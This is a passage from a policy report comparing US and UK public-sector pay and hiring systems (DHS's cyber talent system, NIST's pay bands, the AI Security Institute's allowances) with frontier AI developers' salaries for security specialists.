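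No published study seems to compare cleared and uncleared workers with the same occupation, location and experience. Research on a related question suggests that correcting for such differences could change the estimate a lot. A RAND study of the Defense Department's technical workforce cites earlier work that found only a modest average pay difference between public and private employees in science and engineering, after adjusting for workers' characteristics. The best guess is that employers do pay something for the clearance itself, probably well under $30,000 a year for a given specialist.

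### Who receives the premium

A contractor can offer more money to a cleared candidate, within the rates that its contract allows. A civil servant on the General Schedule is paid by grade, step and location, and a clearance doesn't change any of these. When a contractor fills a cleared post, the government may pay the clearance premium through the contract, although it can't offer the same premium to its own employees.

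On average, contractors earn only slightly more than government employees. In the ClearanceJobs survey, contractors reported an average of $129,264 and government employees $124,404, a gap of less than 4 percent, and the government employees' average had grown faster over the year. The survey's averages for the CIA ($170,906) and the National Security Agency ($152,554) probably mix the two groups, because the breakdown by agency covers the whole sample, more than two-thirds of whom are contractors. These averages are therefore weak evidence that government salaries are generous.

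Most cleared contractors earn no more than the federal pay ceiling of $197,200. Senior cleared IT staff average $147,300 in total compensation and IT managers average $168,028, while a grade 15 federal employee in Washington starts at $169,279 in base pay alone. An agency willing to classify an assessor's post at grade 15 could match what many contractors earn. It would find it harder to match the pay of the most capable specialists, who earn more than these averages.

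RAND's *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis* found that, in every role examined, the Defense Department's civilian cyber staff earn more than their private-sector peers when hired, but private-sector pay almost always overtakes theirs over time. A regulator that needs people with ten years' experience will therefore probably be recruiting from a group that can earn more in the private sector.

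Technology companies' pay is harder for governments to match than contractors' pay. *Comparison of Public and Private Sector Cybersecurity and IT Workforces* (Romanosky, Schwindt and Johnson, 2023) found that employers in the information sector, which includes software companies, paid security analysts 50 percent more on average than the public sector did, and 20 percent more than other private industries. Few of those employers need cleared staff, so clearances can explain little of the difference.

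There is no good public evidence that frontier developers pay extra for a clearance. OpenAI doesn't list a clearance among the factors that determine base pay, and the government experience Anthropic looks for is useful even without a clearance. Protecting a company's own model weights doesn't normally involve classified information. A developer that sells to intelligence agencies would need some cleared employees and might pay more for them. But even the full $31,822 pay gap between Secret and TS/SCI is only about 8 percent of $405,000, where Anthropic's Security Labs salaries start.

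A specialist who moves to a developer can also lose their clearance. A British assessor who spends two years in a job that doesn't require clearance will need fresh vetting to return to government. An American has longer under the new standards, but could still face a full investigation after more than five years away. A regulator can avoid the delay by considering only people with a current clearance, but this excludes most people who have spent recent years defending model weights. The US testing center has taken this approach in an advertisement that requires TS/SCI.

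## The US Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Talent Management System

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can hire cybersecurity specialists outside the General Schedule through its Cyber Talent Management System, and can pay some of them far more than the Schedule's $197,200 ceiling. The system's highest permitted salaries overlap with those that frontier developers advertise. But DHS took almost seven years to open the system, and by May 2024 it had hired only 189 people through it.

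### Seven years of preparation

Congress gave DHS the authority for the system on December 18, 2014. DHS's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), which introduced the rules, describes an exemption from major parts of the law on civil service hiring, grading and pay. DHS published the rules in August 2021, and they took effect on November 15. By then the department had received about $62 million to design and set up the system: $49 million for fiscal years 2016 to 2020 and $13 million for 2021.

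DHS designed a whole new personnel system instead of making a narrower reform, which would probably have been quicker. In *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2024), the department's chief information officer at the time told a House committee that removing a step from the hiring process or adding a pay grade would not have made DHS competitive. He also admitted that the launch had taken too long.

### How DHS sets a salary

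The General Schedule ties pay to the post, but DHS defines the post around the person who holds it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021) defines a "qualified position" as the combination of an employee's skills and the work the employee can do with them. The position ceases to exist when the employee leaves, according to DHS's February 2022 guide for applicants.

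DHS can skip the usual job posting and approach promising candidates directly, Federal News Network reported when the rules came out. Candidates then take online tests, further tests at an assessment center (some simulating work situations) and scenario-based interviews, and must reach the required score at each stage. DHS may also consider other evidence of skill, such as a prize in a federal cybersecurity competition, peer-reviewed research or a patent. DHS counts being a veteran in a candidate's favor when making its final choice, but doesn't have to apply the usual veterans' preference rules.

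These tests are a better way to find a security assessor than the questionnaires common in federal hiring, in which applicants rate their own skills. But the tests may also put off some of the best candidates, because a senior engineer at a frontier developer would have to sit exams to compete for a job that pays less.

DHS assigns each successful candidate to a work level, which has its own salary range. To set a salary within that range, DHS considers the person's skills, their expected contribution and the department's needs, and it can ignore what they earned before. Where local cybersecurity salaries are high, DHS can add a supplement, which counts as part of the salary.

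The system has no pay steps and gives no raises for length of service. DHS considers each employee for a raise at least once a year, so a good specialist doesn't have to wait years for one, and a weak specialist may get none.

Each salary range has a ceiling that depends on the work level. The rules express these ceilings as formulas, and the amounts below apply the formulas to 2026 federal pay rates.

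| Ceiling | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic rate for General Schedule grade 15, step 10 | $164,301 |
| Executive Schedule level IV (also the General Schedule ceiling) | $197,200 |
| Executive Schedule level II | $228,000 |
| Executive Schedule level I | $253,100 |
| Vice President's pay (top of the standard range) | $292,300 |
| 150 percent of Executive Schedule level I (top of the extended range) | $379,650 |

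At the lower work levels, the system can pay less than the General Schedule. An employee in the salary range with the lowest ceiling can earn at most $164,301, even with the local supplement. That is less than a grade 15 employee in Washington earns at step 1.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, or someone acting for the Secretary, must approve by name each person paid a salary in the extended range. Only employees on renewable appointments, which last up to three years at a time, can receive these salaries. All new employees also serve three years of probation, compared with one year for most federal workers, so a specialist recruited at a salary in the extended range would spend the whole first term on probation.

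DHS calls its bonuses "recognition payments". It can offer new employees up to 20 percent of their starting salary if they commit to staying for six months to three years. Existing employees can get up to 20 percent, or up to 50 percent with the Secretary's approval. Salary, bonuses and some other payments together can't exceed an annual limit of $253,100 or $292,300, depending on the salary range, and the employee forfeits anything above it. Someone earning more than $292,300 apparently can't receive a bonus.

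Suppose DHS hires a senior specialist in attacks on server hardware to work in Washington. The regulation sets limits rather than salaries, so the figures here are assumed. DHS sets the salary at $215,000 and adds a local supplement of 10 percent, for a total of $236,500. This is $39,300, or 20 percent, above the General Schedule ceiling. DHS also offers the maximum hiring bonus, 20 percent of the total, or $47,300.

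If the specialist's annual limit is $253,100, only $16,600 of the bonus fits in a full calendar year. If the bonus were paid as a lump sum, the specialist would lose the other $30,700. But the rules allow installments, and three annual payments of about $15,770 would just fit. A raise of more than about $830 during that time would then reduce the bonus, unless the limit also rose.

The specialist would still earn about $30,000 less in salary than the minimum OpenAI advertises for an infrastructure security engineer. With the Secretary's approval, DHS could close that gap by paying up to the extended ceiling of $379,650, which is well within OpenAI's range for that job but below the minimum for Anthropic's Security Labs. DHS can't offer equity, so total compensation at an AI developer could still be much higher. The ceilings also follow federal pay rather than the market. The top of the standard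 range has risen only 14 percent since 2021, when Federal News Network reported it as $255,800.

The rules also let DHS appoint an expert to work without pay, which could suit someone who has made a fortune from a developer's shares. The expert can skip the assessments, but the Secretary must approve each appointment, and the expert must be someone who could otherwise have earned at least $197,200.

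### Hires against targets

DHS expected to make 150 job offers by the end of the system's first fiscal year, in September 2022. A month before then, it had made about four hires, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022). By the following spring it had made 80, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). Hysen's testimony gives the total for May 2024.

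| Date | Months since launch | Total hires | Average hires per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 9 | About 4 | Less than 1 |
| April 2023 | 17 | 80 | About 9 |
| May 2024 | 30 | 189 | About 8 |

Hysen described this as "exponential growth", but the monthly hiring rate seems to have leveled off after the first year. At eight hires a month, DHS would have needed about 20 years to fill the nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies it had at the time, even if nobody left.

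DHS had plenty of applicants. It received nearly 25,000 applications and made about 345 offers, or roughly one for every 72 applications. It also had a pool of more than 1,000 people who had passed the assessments, though some may have had the wrong specialty or too little experience for the vacancies. Still, DHS had qualified people and empty posts at the same time, which suggests that much of the delay came after the tests, when managers chose candidates and officials vetted them. Higher salaries would do little to shorten those stages.

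DHS doesn't appear to have published an average time to hire. The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. Hysen told the committee that security clearances sometimes determined how soon new employees could start.

More than half of the people hired were at the entry or developmental level. DHS placed 46 of them in a class of its honors program for people early in their careers. So at most about 90 hires were experienced specialists, managers or executives, and few of those probably had the mix of hardware, insider threat and intelligence experience that an assessment team needs.

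Hysen also reported a two-year retention rate of 94 percent, compared with an average of 80 percent in the technology industry. But DHS had hired only about four people by August 2022, so almost nobody could have completed two years by June 2024. The 94 percent is probably the share of everyone hired since the launch who still worked there, many of whom had joined only a few months earlier. Hysen himself said DHS needed data over a longer period.

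The first hires went to the chief information officer's office and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the government's civilian cyber defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency joined in 2023. By August 2026, DHS's *Resources* page for applicants also listed the department's policy office and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

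ICE adopted the system to fill technical jobs faster. Its acting chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said in November 2025 that he wanted to use it more, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). He praised the salaries and the exam, which he said ensured that anyone who passed was well qualified. His office had received more than 60,000 applications that year and was using AI to sort résumés, which he said took three or four days instead of at least two years. The article doesn't give a number of ICE hires, and its totals for the department are still the 345 offers and 189 hires from 2024. But ICE's interest suggests that managers value the system when they have money and a strong political reason to hire.

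### Cuts at the cyber agency

CISA, by contrast, shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in the latest count available to MeriTalk in June 2026, a fall of 28 percent. Many of those who left in the first half of 2025 had accepted a government resignation offer, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). By January 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, at least 998 people had quit, lost their jobs or transferred, including 65 whom the administration had forced to move to other agencies.

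The reason was partly political, and no salary system could have protected the agency from that. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports, citing a source, that President Trump associated CISA with its former director's statement that the 2020 election had been secure.

The talent system's three-year probation period may have made its recruits easier to dismiss. The cuts included employees on probation, among them members of CISA's red team, who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. DHS had hired so few people through the system before August 2022 that nearly all of its recruits were still on probation when the cuts began. DHS doesn't seem to have published how many of them left. Any red-team members among them would have had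 some of the skills a security assessor needs.

CISA's plans have changed repeatedly since then. In November 2025 its then acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff that about 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant and that CISA would use the talent system more to hire both junior staff and experienced experts, according to a memo that Cybersecurity Dive obtained. About two months later he said the agency had the staff it needed. In March 2026 his successor, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). In June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, raised the number to about 600. But the administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, MeriTalk reported.

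By September 2026, about 250 CISA recruits were waiting for security clearances, Andersen told reporters (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Some of them may take other jobs before they can start. A specialist thinking of leaving a frontier developer would also have good reason to doubt that a CISA job would last, whatever it paid.

### Paying people to stay

CISA also paid specialists more through its Cyber Incentive program, which began in 2015 and gave extra money to employees who might otherwise leave the government. The agency was supposed to consider a set of qualifications when choosing recipients. FedScoop reported that CISA spent more than $100 million on the program in recent years. The department's inspector general found that CISA had used the payments incorrectly, "wasted taxpayer funds" and risked losing the specialists the program was meant to keep.

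People hired through the talent system can't receive standard federal retention incentives. In its guide for applicants, DHS argues that they need these less because their salaries already reflect their skills and the market. This approach is sounder in principle, since DHS tests a person's skills before setting the salary. But raises and bonuses still depend on officials judging an employee's contribution fairly, and a department that can't decide who deserves a retention payment may have much the same trouble with raises.

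In January 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that DHS fully met 14 of 15 recommended practices for planning its cybersecurity workforce, far more than the four other departments examined. That finding concerned only planning, and within months CISA had begun to lose about a third of its staff.

### Was the system too slow and too small?

By 2024, some lawmakers doubted that the system was working, because DHS had introduced it so slowly, according to Federal News Network. The Defense Department's experience supports their doubts. It received a similar authority in 2015 and created the Cyber Excepted Service, a separate personnel system for its civilian cyber staff. By April 2021, DHS had yet to hire anyone through its system, while the Defense Department had used direct-hire authorities to hire 4,200 people since 2019, as Federal News Network reported in 2021.

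The comparison is a little unfair, since the Defense Department is much larger and has far more cyber jobs to fill. RAND also found that private-sector pay almost always overtakes the Defense Department's later in a career, and fast hiring doesn't prevent that. DHS was trying to fix this problem with salaries that can rise as quickly as a person's skills. Hysen's defense of the design is reasonable on this point, because neither direct hiring nor one extra grade would let an agency pay an exceptional specialist $290,000.

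The small number of hires matters less for a regulator than for DHS. A public body that judges developers' defenses might need a few dozen assessors, so a hiring system that found 30 excellent ones in two years would succeed even if it rejected thousands of other applicants. The delay is a more serious problem, because a regulator that waited seven years for its pay rules would miss several generations of models, and frontier developers' salaries and share prices could change completely in that time.

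DHS chose much of the complexity itself. Mullin criticized the department more generally in June 2026, telling lawmakers that Congress gives it authority and it then writes rules that get in its own way. A regulator could copy the parts that matter most for recruiting assessors (individual salaries, a high pay ceiling and freedom from grades) and leave out most of the rest. It would still need to test skills, but a panel of experienced specialists could probably test a few dozen senior people without a national testing program.

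### Hiring people to judge AI developers

There is no public evidence that DHS has used the system to hire anyone to judge a frontier developer's defenses. Its recruits work mainly on protecting government networks and helping the operators of critical infrastructure. In 2024 the recruits covered 17 specialties, and Hysen said DHS could add others related to AI. He was building a separate AI Corps of 50 people, but its job was to help DHS use AI, including against fentanyl trafficking and child abuse.

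Under Executive Order 14409, CISA helps develop the classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers after consulting CISA's director and others, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Even if CISA hired people for this work through the talent system, they wouldn't be examining developers' defenses.

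The order directs the Office of Personnel Management to hire more cyber staff through a different federal recruitment program, the US Tech Force, which had brought in only ten people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

DHS could probably hire security assessors under its existing rules if the government gave it the job of inspecting developers, since protecting model weights is cybersecurity work. Other departments can't use the system, because the law covers only DHS's own cybersecurity mission. That excludes the government's AI testing center, which is in the Commerce Department. Commerce fully met three of the 15 workforce planning practices in GAO's review.

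## The US government's AI testing center and its pay bands

The testing center's parent agency, NIST, has had its own pay system for decades. It caps most staff's pay at $197,200, the same ceiling as the General Schedule. The center has still recruited some very capable people, but by the autumn of 2026 it had a small budget, no permanent director and no open vacancies.

### What the center does

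The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, FedScoop reported. President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the center became CAISSI. Congress has never formally authorized the center, so an administration can rename or reorganize it without a vote.

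Developers work with the center voluntarily. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams, but none of the descriptions mentions checking whether a developer could stop a state from stealing its model weights. The Agent Security team comes closest, but it studies attacks that change how a model behaves, such as hijacking an AI agent or poisoning a model's training data.

The Cyber team measures how well AI models can break into computer systems, so it needs people who know how to do that themselves. Because a security assessor would need much of the same knowledge, the team's job advertisement is a good guide to what the US government might offer one, even though the jobs are different.

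### How the pay bands work

In 1986 Congress told NIST and the Office of Personnel Management to design an alternative to the General Schedule, and ten years later it extended the experiment indefinitely. The resulting system has fewer, wider pay ranges, called bands, and ties raises to performance. Scientists and engineers are on the five-band ZP scale.

NIST's job advertisements treat General Schedule grade 12 as equivalent to pay band ZP-III, and grade 14 to ZP-IV. NIST's pay chart for Washington, *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), uses the same locality payment and ceiling as the General Schedule.

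| NIST band | Matching General Schedule grades | Washington salaries for those grades in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ZP-III | Up to 12 | Up to about $133,000 |
| ZP-IV | 13 and 14 | $121,785–$187,093 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 |

Wide bands help a manager hire a talented 28-year-old because salary depends less on years of service, but they don't help recruit someone who already earns more than $197,200.

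The center usually advertises the ZP-IV and ZP-V bands together. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco, listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. Two months later, the Cyber team offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a specialist in cyber offense, according to *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026), a listing on the job board FreshGovJobs. Both ends of the range had risen by about 1 percent, in line with federal pay.

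The closest equivalent job at an AI developer is probably Anthropic's offensive security research engineer, whose minimum salary of $320,000 is 62 percent more than the center's maximum.

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets NIST exceed the ceiling by appointing up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff at salaries up to the Vice President's, which is $292,300 in 2026. That is within the range OpenAI advertises for infrastructure security and insider threat engineers, but below the minimum for its senior offensive security post. The 15 places are for all of NIST, whose other laboratories may want some of them, and the authority expires on August 9, 2027. NIST doesn't appear to have published how many of the places it has filled, or whether any are at the center.

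### The cyber offense advertisement

The Cyber team wanted someone to connect its tests of AI models with real attackers' methods and to brief senior officials on the results. Applications were open from February 3 to 17, 2026. NIST used direct-hire authority but still set several conditions.

Experience in offensive work was the most obviously relevant. ZP-IV applicants needed a year of advanced work in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, or taking software apart to see how it works. ZP-V applicants needed a year at expert level, including experience judging what a technical capability means for national security. These requirements are sensible for this job and would be for an assessor too, but they exclude most people in cybersecurity, who work on defense or compliance.

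Applicants also needed a bachelor's degree in computer science, or in another subject with at least 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing, including calculus. This rules out self-taught hackers, some of whom are very good, and people who studied history or languages and learned in the military how to break into systems.

The center can avoid this rule. NIST's advertisement for a technical post on the Frontier Assessment team, which assesses the general capabilities of American and foreign models, covers the same two pay bands but doesn't require a degree, and applicants can qualify only through experience. The reason seems to be that NIST classed the cyber post as computer science and this one as information technology. An agency could probably advertise for security assessors under information technology and consider people without degrees, with no change in the law.

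The clearance condition was much more restrictive. Applicants needed a current TS/SCI clearance because the job required immediate access to classified intelligence. This excluded even former intelligence staff who now worked at developers if their access had lapsed. If the center could wait several months, it could sponsor a strong candidate for a clearance. The Frontier Assessment advertisement doesn't require a clearance, though all staff must be US citizens.

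The job was also insecure. NIST could require a one-year trial period, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. Officials may consider the agency's needs and interests as well as performance, so someone could lose the job despite excellent work. NIST could extend the appointment to a total of four years without a new hiring competition. A contractor's employee with a mortgage might reasonably hesitate to take the job, and an engineer who would forfeit unvested shares has even more to lose.

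The following example starts with 1,000 Americans who have the necessary offensive skills and uses invented percentages to show the combined effect of these conditions.

| Condition | Share of the remaining people who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive skills | | 1,000 |
| Current TS/SCI clearance | 40% | 400 |
| Suitable degree | 70% | 280 |
| Willing to accept the trial period and four-year limit | 50% | 140 |
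| Willing to work for $197,200 or less | 25% | 35 |

Only some of those 35 would see the advertisement within two weeks, and fewer would want to change jobs then. If the other percentages stayed the same, the number would rise to 50 without the degree requirement, to 70 if twice the share found the salary acceptable, or to about 88 without the clearance requirement.

Most cleared contractors earn less than the federal ceiling, so a salary near $197,200 may appeal to many of them, but most uncleared engineers at frontier developers would take a pay cut. Dropping the clearance requirement without raising the salary would probably add far fewer willing candidates than the example suggests. Raising the salary while keeping the requirement would do little to attract people from developers. To recruit people who have defended model weights, the center would probably have to raise the salary and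 drop the requirement.

### Budget and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also puts the budget at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a total of about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

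The center's British counterpart has about eight times as much money according to the Associated Press and almost six times as much according to Transformer. Most of the difference between these ratios disappears once the loan is included. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

NIST's careers page doesn't give the center's headcount, and Transformer reports only that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The budget sets a rough limit, since $10 million would pay about 50 people at the federal pay ceiling, with nothing left for benefits, travel or computing, which can be expensive for an organization that tests frontier models.

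Fifteen experts at the Vice President's salary of about $290,000 would cost about $4.4 million a year, or 44 percent of the center's appropriation. Even with the legal authority to pay specialists that much, the center might be able to afford only a few.

The center was not hiring in September 2026, so security specialists interested in government work had no jobs there to apply for. NIST's careers page, updated on September 30, lists each of the center's six teams as "not hiring at this time". The Applied Systems team, which studies AI in real-world use, still took part in a research fellowship with two application rounds a year.

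### Changes at the top

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The Associated Press reported other departures but didn't give a number or the reasons.

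The center's place in government has been just as uncertain. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed the plan to a report by The Information. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

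Some observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. Critics worry that political appointees could soften its findings to please the technology industry. An assessor would have particular reason to worry, since a finding that a large American company can't protect its models from China would be politically sensitive.

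In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center resume, and his office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November the Associated Press described publication as still halted.

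### Is pay the main obstacle?

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that federal pay keeps people away. It says that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive total compensation of twice the federal cap, and that senior researchers get five times the cap or more. At the current cap, that would be about $394,000 for new PhDs and $986,000 or more for senior researchers. The proposal also argues that federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit quickly.

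These figures describe AI researchers and include more than base pay, so they overstate the salary gap for security staff. But the gap in base pay alone is large enough to discourage many people. NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" in the cyber offense advertisement, but a severe shortage is one of the legal grounds for direct hiring, and NIST used the same sentence in its advertisement for the Frontier Assessment team. This makes the statement weaker evidence of a shortage, and it doesn't show that the salary caused one.

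Transformer argues the opposite, that the center has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. Its article, written while Fall was still director, reported that the center's technical staff were widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former head of model alignment at OpenAI. Budd's letter also praises the center's experts and calls them a trusted resource for developers. These are opinions rather than measurements of quality, but someone with Christiano's record could have earned far more elsewhere.

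The center has good staff but little influence. Transformer reports that the center tested an Anthropic model days before the administration used export controls to take the company's Mythos and Fable models offline, but that its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. The June executive order then gave the National Security Agency, rather than the center, the leading role in the classified benchmark. An ambitious specialist might accept half the salary to influence national policy, but would be less likely to accept it to write reports that nobody has to read.

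Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have too few people or too little access. But it may also report its findings privately, so the comparison doesn't prove much about the quality of its staff.

Funding and politics currently seem to matter more than pay. The center has closed recruitment on every team, so a higher salary ceiling can't bring in new staff for now. If low salaries were the main problem, the center would probably have vacancies it couldn't fill. The two changes of director and the halt to publication also happened without any change in the pay scale.

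Pay could still become the main obstacle if the center had to assess developers' defenses. Its current staff were willing to accept federal salaries, but a small research group needs only a few such people. A team of several dozen assessors would need people from fields such as hardware security and insider threats, where the chance to do interesting AI research may attract fewer candidates. Nobody has tested whether the center could hire them for $197,200.

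The administration's ban on publishing also connects the two explanations, because it took away one of the few benefits that the center could offer in place of money. The Federation of American Scientists argues that many top industry researchers have sought university posts at much lower salaries because they want more freedom in their research. A government laboratory that let its staff publish could attract similar people. The ban probably matters less to security assessors, since much of their work would have to stay confidential anyway.

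The Federation proposes a separate national AI laboratory, which an outside organization would run for the Commerce Department. Such laboratories can hire outside the civil service, from the same pools as industry. A small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent ones have taken about 18 months to set up. Commerce already sponsors a cybersecurity center of this kind, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. Employing assessors there might be quicker than setting up a new laboratory, though the Federation doesn't propose this.

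### Bills to fund the center

Two House proposals from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the center a basis in law and more money. The House science committee unanimously approved the more modest one, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a much longer draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

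| | Annual funding | Experts paid up to the Vice President's salary |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | Up to $10 million in 2026, plus the loan | 15 across all of NIST, until August 2027 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | 15 at the center |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million, 2027–2029, plus fees | No limit on numbers |

The amounts in the bills are authorizations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he offered the committee an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew both. He said that nobody yet knew the right amount or the right number of experts. According to Transformer, the sum was lower because House rules kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

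Even a $20 million budget would make the higher salaries more realistic, since fifteen experts paid the maximum salary would take up 22 percent of it, half the present share. The bill would also have the center evaluate and improve security measures against threats such as supply chain attacks, and support voluntary standards for data center and hardware security. These tasks are closer to an assessor's work than anything the six teams now describe.

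But the bill wouldn't let the center inspect a developer that refused. It keeps the agreements voluntary and expressly denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority. It also bars any government from using information a developer shares with the center to regulate that developer's related activities. A specialist hired under the bill could tell a developer that its defenses were weak, but the developer could ignore the advice.

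The Great American AI Act would go further by requiring large developers to publish how they protect their model weights and to undergo audits by private verification organizations. The center would license those organizations and review their reports, and it could refer suspected violations to the Attorney General. It would need enough expertise of its own to notice when an auditor had been too lenient. To cover its costs, the center could charge fees to the auditors and large developers, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. This would make its budget more stable, but the center would depend partly on the companies under review.

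By the summer, the draft looked unlikely to pass because it would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Unless Congress acts by August 9, 2027, NIST will lose its authority to pay 15 experts above the normal ceiling.

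## The UK AI Security Institute's allowances and hiring exceptions

Britain's AI Security Institute nearly doubles the pay of its top specialists by adding an allowance to the ordinary civil-service salary for their grade. It can also hire some of them without open competition. The institute has recruited from frontier developers on these terms, but its top advertised salary is £145,000. Its published work is about how models behave rather than how well companies protect those models.

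### Base pay and the technical allowance

The institute advertises technical jobs at five levels, 3 to 7. Each salary combines base pay, which appears to follow standard civil-service rates, with a technical allowance, which is extra money for scarce technical skills. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an open invitation to cybersecurity experts that was live in November 2026.

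| Level | Base pay | Technical allowance | Base pay plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

The institute calls the total "take-home salary", though employees still have to pay tax on it.

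Levels 6 and 7 have the same base pay, so they are presumably the same civil-service grade. A specialist who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 gets £10,000 more, all of it as an allowance. A US manager has no comparable way to raise the salary of an employee at the top of General Schedule grade 15. The British institute can pay an expert in breaking into networks almost twice as much as a policy official on the same grade.

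The allowance shrinks when base pay rises. The institute's older advertisement, *Cyber Security researcher*, offered the same totals but with base pay of only £35,720 at Level 3 and £68,770 at Levels 6 and 7. Two advertisements from April 2026 still used the older rates. By November, base pay at Level 7 was £7,705 higher and the allowance £7,705 lower, so a new recruit's total cash pay was still £145,000. It isn't clear whether the institute also cut the allowances of existing staff.

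Departments normally pay technical staff under the digital, data and technology (DDaT) pay framework, which covers standard jobs such as software developer. The institute keeps its posts outside the framework, arguing that they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI architectures. That argument is reasonable for a research scientist, but the institute also uses it in *Technical Programme Manager, AISI*, where familiarity with frontier AI is only desirable. The exemption therefore seems to cover its technical jobs in general.

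Security assessors could benefit from such a broad exemption, because some of them would know much more about server hardware than about AI architectures. If the government employed them in a separate body, it might have to justify higher pay again.

### What the pension adds

The institute's employees can join the civil-service pension scheme. According to the institute's *Expression of Interest*, a general invitation to researchers from August 2026, the employer contributes 28.97 percent of base pay. That is about £19,900 a year on the older Level 7 base of £68,770. If the rate hasn't changed, it is about £22,200 on the November base, and total Level 7 compensation, including base pay, allowance and pension contribution, is about £167,000.

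An April 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, AISI*, implies a much more generous pension. In it, the institute's parent department promises to contribute £24,624 alongside a salary of £85,000. That is 28.97 percent of the full salary, although only £42,495 of the salary was base pay.

| Employer's annual contribution, using April 2026 base pay | Level 4 (£85,000) | Level 7 (£145,000) |
|---|---|---|
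| 28.97 percent of base pay | £12,300 | £19,900 |
| 28.97 percent of base pay plus allowance | £24,600 | £42,000 |

The smaller figures are probably correct, because the August document limits the contribution to base pay. The April figure seems to come from a standard sentence that a recruitment website fills in by multiplying the advertised salary by the pension rate. The programme manager advertisement has the same sentence and amount. A candidate who believed the April figure would overestimate the contribution by about £12,000 a year at Level 4, or by £22,000 if they made the same mistake at Level 7.

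Specialists paid through an allowance therefore get a smaller employer pension contribution relative to their salary. A Level 7 specialist gets about 15 percent, compared with 29 percent for an ordinary civil servant. The difference matters most to someone planning a long career in the public sector.

Even with the pension, the institute's top package is about a fifth of the £794,000 per employee that OpenAI's London subsidiary spent on wages and salaries in 2025. However, that average is a poor guide to what security staff earn.

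### Hiring without open competition

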